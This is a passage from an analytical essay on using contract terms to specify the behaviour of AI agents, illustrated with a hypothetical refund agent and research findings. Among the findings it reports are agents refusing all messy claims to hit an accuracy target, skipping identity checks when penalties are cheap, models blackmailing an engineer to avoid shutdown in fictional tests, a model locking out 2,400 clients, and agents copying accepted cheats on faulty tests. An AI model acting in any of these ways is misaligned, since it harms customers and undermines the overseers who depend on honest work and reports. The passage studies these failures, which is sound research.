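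Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, examines the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues to make agents "legal actors", which would have legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. She looks for precedents in existing law, including Spain's, and questions whether developers can make legal compliance a dependable part of an agent's design. Another criticism is that an AI system that understood what people want would follow the good laws anyway. Even if so, a retailer can check a refund far more easily against a statute than against what people want.

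Law is also incomplete. Anthropic argued in its dispute with the Pentagon that the law had gaps on surveillance, and no statute requires a refund agent to be 95% accurate. A contract can set that accuracy requirement, and public law can protect outsiders, whom the contract does not protect.

### An agent that refuses the hard cases

A specification built from contract terms also rewards whatever the parties found easy to measure. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 how this can go wrong when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield repeat their example of a teacher paid by test scores, who spends more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. The school may do better to pay a fixed salary.

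Suppose a clerk earns $1 per refund decision and nothing for writing explanations to customers. In an hour, she can make 20 decisions or write 5 careful explanations. An hour of explanations costs her $20, so she writes none. If the employer can tell careful explanations from careless ones, it could pay $4 for each careful one, which would make an hour of either task worth the same to her. If it can't, it could pay her by the hour.

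The refund agent can meet its target in a similar way. Suppose that in one month it handles 9,500 ordinary requests and gets 98% of them right. It also receives 500 messy claims, of which 300 are valid and 200 are not. If it examines these claims, it gets 60% of each group right. It could instead refuse them all.

| | Examines the messy requests | Refuses them all |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on ordinary requests | 190 | 190 |
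| Errors on messy requests | 200 | 300 |
| Total accuracy | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| Valid messy claims refused | 120 | 300 |
| Invalid messy claims paid | 80 | 0 |

Both agents meet the 95% guarantee. At $80 a claim, the agent that refuses every messy claim pays out $20,800 less per month than the careful one, and if each careful examination costs $1 in computing, the seller saves $500. Both parties to the contract gain, at least until the lamp store loses customers. Training the agent to reach 95% as cheaply as possible might well produce this result, whereas training it to maximise accuracy wouldn't, because examining the claims scores higher.

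The retailer could add a separate minimum for messy requests. If the reviewer labelled 100 of them a month and required 50 correct decisions, the careful agent would fail about 2% of the time, and the agent that refuses everything would pass about 3% of the time. But the agent could then put less effort into something else, such as explaining its refusals.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw two suggestions from economics. One is to deliberately weaken the reward for the measured task. They think a self-driving car may need a smaller reward for speed than designers could give it, so that the much less reliable reward for courtesy to other drivers has some effect. The other is to reward the system for the wider results of its work, which for the retailer might include whether customers come back. That signal is slow and depends on many other things, so it could only roughly correct the accuracy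 target.

The multitask problem is probably the most damaging to the strong claim. It does less harm to the weak claim, because the retailer's policy can still require a fair look at every request even if the contract measures only some results.

### Penalties that work as prices

Courts usually order a company that breaks a contract to pay money, so a company can decide that a breach is worth the cost. Suppose the seller owes the retailer $80 for every error above 5% of decisions. The seller switches to a cheaper model, which saves $2,000 a month but makes 20 errors a month over the limit. It pays the retailer $1,600 and keeps $400. Economists often defend such breaches because the retailer is compensated and the seller is better off.

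That defence fails when money can't repair the harm. Suppose the contract charges the seller $10,000 each time the agent gives one customer's address to another, and the seller trains the agent to maximise savings minus expected penalties. Skipping an identity check saves 5 cents and adds a one-in-a-million chance of revealing an address:

expected penalty = $10,000 × 0.000001 = $0.01

The agent would skip the check every time. At 120,000 requests a year, it would reveal a customer's address about once every eight years, possibly to someone the customer had moved to escape.

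Raising the penalty above $50,000 would lead the agent to make the check, but the parties would have to put a dollar value on the harm before knowing whom it would hurt, and the agent might skip the check again if it became slightly slower. A defender of contracts has a better reply, which is that contracts can also prohibit actions. The seller can train the agent to treat disclosure as forbidden however much it would save, and the retailer can keep addresses out of the agent's reach, as the payment system does with refunds above $200. This fits the weak claim that a contract can supply limits.

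### Many customers and late verdicts

One model may serve thousands of businesses. If the retailer allows returns for 30 days and another shop allows 90, the developer can't train the model to treat both rules as the single correct answer. It can instead leave each shop's terms to the standing instructions and train the model to follow whichever terms it receives.

Developers already work in layers like this. OpenAI's Model Spec covers how a model should handle conflicting instructions, as well as safety, honesty and style (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). Rules on conflicting instructions can easily handle the two return periods. But the developer writes those rules, so a customer's contract terms can't be the whole specification and can only cover what the developer's rules leave open.

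Timing is also a difficulty, because the agent has to decide within seconds whether to refuse a refund, while an arbitrator may rule months later on whether the refusal was a breach. A promise of "materially accurate" outputs gives the agent almost no guidance when a customer returns a lamp with a cracked base and no receipt.

When a contract doesn't cover a situation, people predict what a court or a neighbour would think, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that AI systems do the same. Kolt and colleagues describe work on collections of past decisions that could guide a system in new cases, much as precedents guide a judge. A retailer, for example, could build such a collection from 200 of its own disputed refunds, each with the reviewer's ruling and reasons.

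### Whether models follow written rules

All these replies depend on a model doing roughly what a document tells it to. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) tested 16 models against the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The study split the rules into 118 statements and had a model write 20 test prompts for each. It used each company's own model to judge whether its answers complied, on the reasoning that a developer's model should at least satisfy the developer's rules in its own judgement. Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. Google's figure is hard to interpret because its rules came from a 2022 paper about an earlier chatbot called Sparrow.

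The AI judges also caused problems. One OpenAI rule required models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to stick to generic advice and disclaim expertise. When models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked them as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues think the judges followed the rule's narrow wording and missed its spirit. A human judge reading a contract could have considered its purpose, but a seller that trained its model on the literal verdicts would teach it to withhold CPR instructions.

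Newer models follow their developers' rules much better. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, a 2026 audit, used an AI auditor to put models in adversarial scenarios and checked the suspicious transcripts against each developer's rules. Violations of Anthropic's constitution fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. Violations of OpenAI's Model Spec fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. The scenarios were designed to cause trouble, so a 2.0% rate doesn't mean a retailer would see 200 violations in 10,000 ordinary requests. The remaining failures can be serious. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 locked out 2,400 clients at 3 a.m. after waiting three minutes for a human to answer.

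Those rules came from the developer. A retailer would want to know whether a model follows rules that the customer supplies, and the results there are worse. The Aithos Foundation put agents into simulated European businesses and gave them tasks that would break EU law. In one, an executive asks an assistant to book a dental appointment and hide from the receptionist that it is an AI. The foundation reports in *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026) that models complied with the law 31% of the time by default. Telling them to follow it, with the text of the law and examples of the exact breaches to avoid, raised this to 44%. The best model reached about 70%.

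The title makes the agents sound more lawless than they were. As one reader pointed out, the same business had told the agents both to obey the law and to do something illegal, and they often followed the illegal instruction. Another reader found this realistic, since a legal department might write the standing instructions and a marketing department the task. The result is still a problem for a seller that plans to put its contract in the agent's instructions, because a manager's later message could easily override a term that the companies spent weeks negotiating.

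Aithos also checked whether models took actions that their own makers' usage policies forbid. The rate ranged from 2% of runs for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3. These rates come from unchecked scores by AI judges, and most of the policies address users and don't describe how the model will behave.

GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* distinguishes behavioural evidence, such as evaluations and incident reports, from process evidence about what the developer did to make its model comply. The retailer's own audits provide no process evidence, so its contract should require the seller to supply some.

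### Training on the contract's own test

If instructions are unreliable, the seller might train the agent on the contract instead. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason for caution. In fictional dilemmas, older Claude models sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted temptation, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

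Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of them lowered it to about 1%. In a third set, Claude gave thoughtful advice to users facing dilemmas, and none of the conversations tested the assistant itself. This set worked about as well with one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model trained on it also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour.

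Direct training on test-like cases lowered the misconduct score on the test without improving results on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect while leaving much of it in place. A seller that adopted the strong claim would train its agent this way on the retailer's acceptance test. After training on a few hundred foreign-date requests from the test set, the agent would pass, but the retailer would no longer know whether the agent could handle a Danish receipt. The weak claim avoids this problem as long as the seller trains on the specification and the retailer keeps the test cases private.

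Researchers disagree about how well training on a specification works. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results from a similar method. On realistic chat and agent tests, a model trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same as one trained on documents about misaligned AI. Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

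Training seems to work better on failures that somebody has already defined and measured. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods reduced the problems significantly, and the improvement carried over to larger models and to a benchmark that wasn't used in training. A contract that defines a failure precisely, such as a false statement about the returns policy, could give a seller a similarly clear problem to train against, provided the final test uses cases that weren't used in training.

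### What agents learn from acceptance and rejection

Contract law relies on people noticing that breach has consequences. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested something similar in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents wrote programs that had to pass several tests, but one test was faulty and rejected correct code. An agent could act honestly by submitting the correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or dishonestly by writing code that passed the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

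A sentence resembling an acceptance clause made agents cheat more often. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when they read that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Both groups had the same rule against cheating. A seller that copied "the buyer shall accept any system that passes the test" into its agent's instructions might therefore weaken the other rules there.

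Seeing a teammate's cheat had an even larger effect. If a shared record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats still cheated. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance cut copying only from 96% to 68%. The record apparently gave agents a working method for cheating as well as a signal that cheating was allowed, and the rejection removed only the signal.

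These agents lost nothing when a reviewer rejected their work, and no training followed, so the experiments don't show that penalties in training would fail. The experiments also covered only programming. But a refund agent that reads old case files is in a similar situation. If an earlier agent met its target by marking difficult claims as "withdrawn by customer", and the reviewer flagged this as wrong, the current agent might still learn to do the same from the files. The retailer would be wise to keep flagged cases out of the records its agents can read.

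Explicit warnings worked better than rejection. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. Only 12 cheated after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 after two warnings. Cheating also varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. Under a contract that counts only passed tests, those honest reports would be failures, so the parties should agree that an agent passes a faulty test case by correctly reporting the fault.
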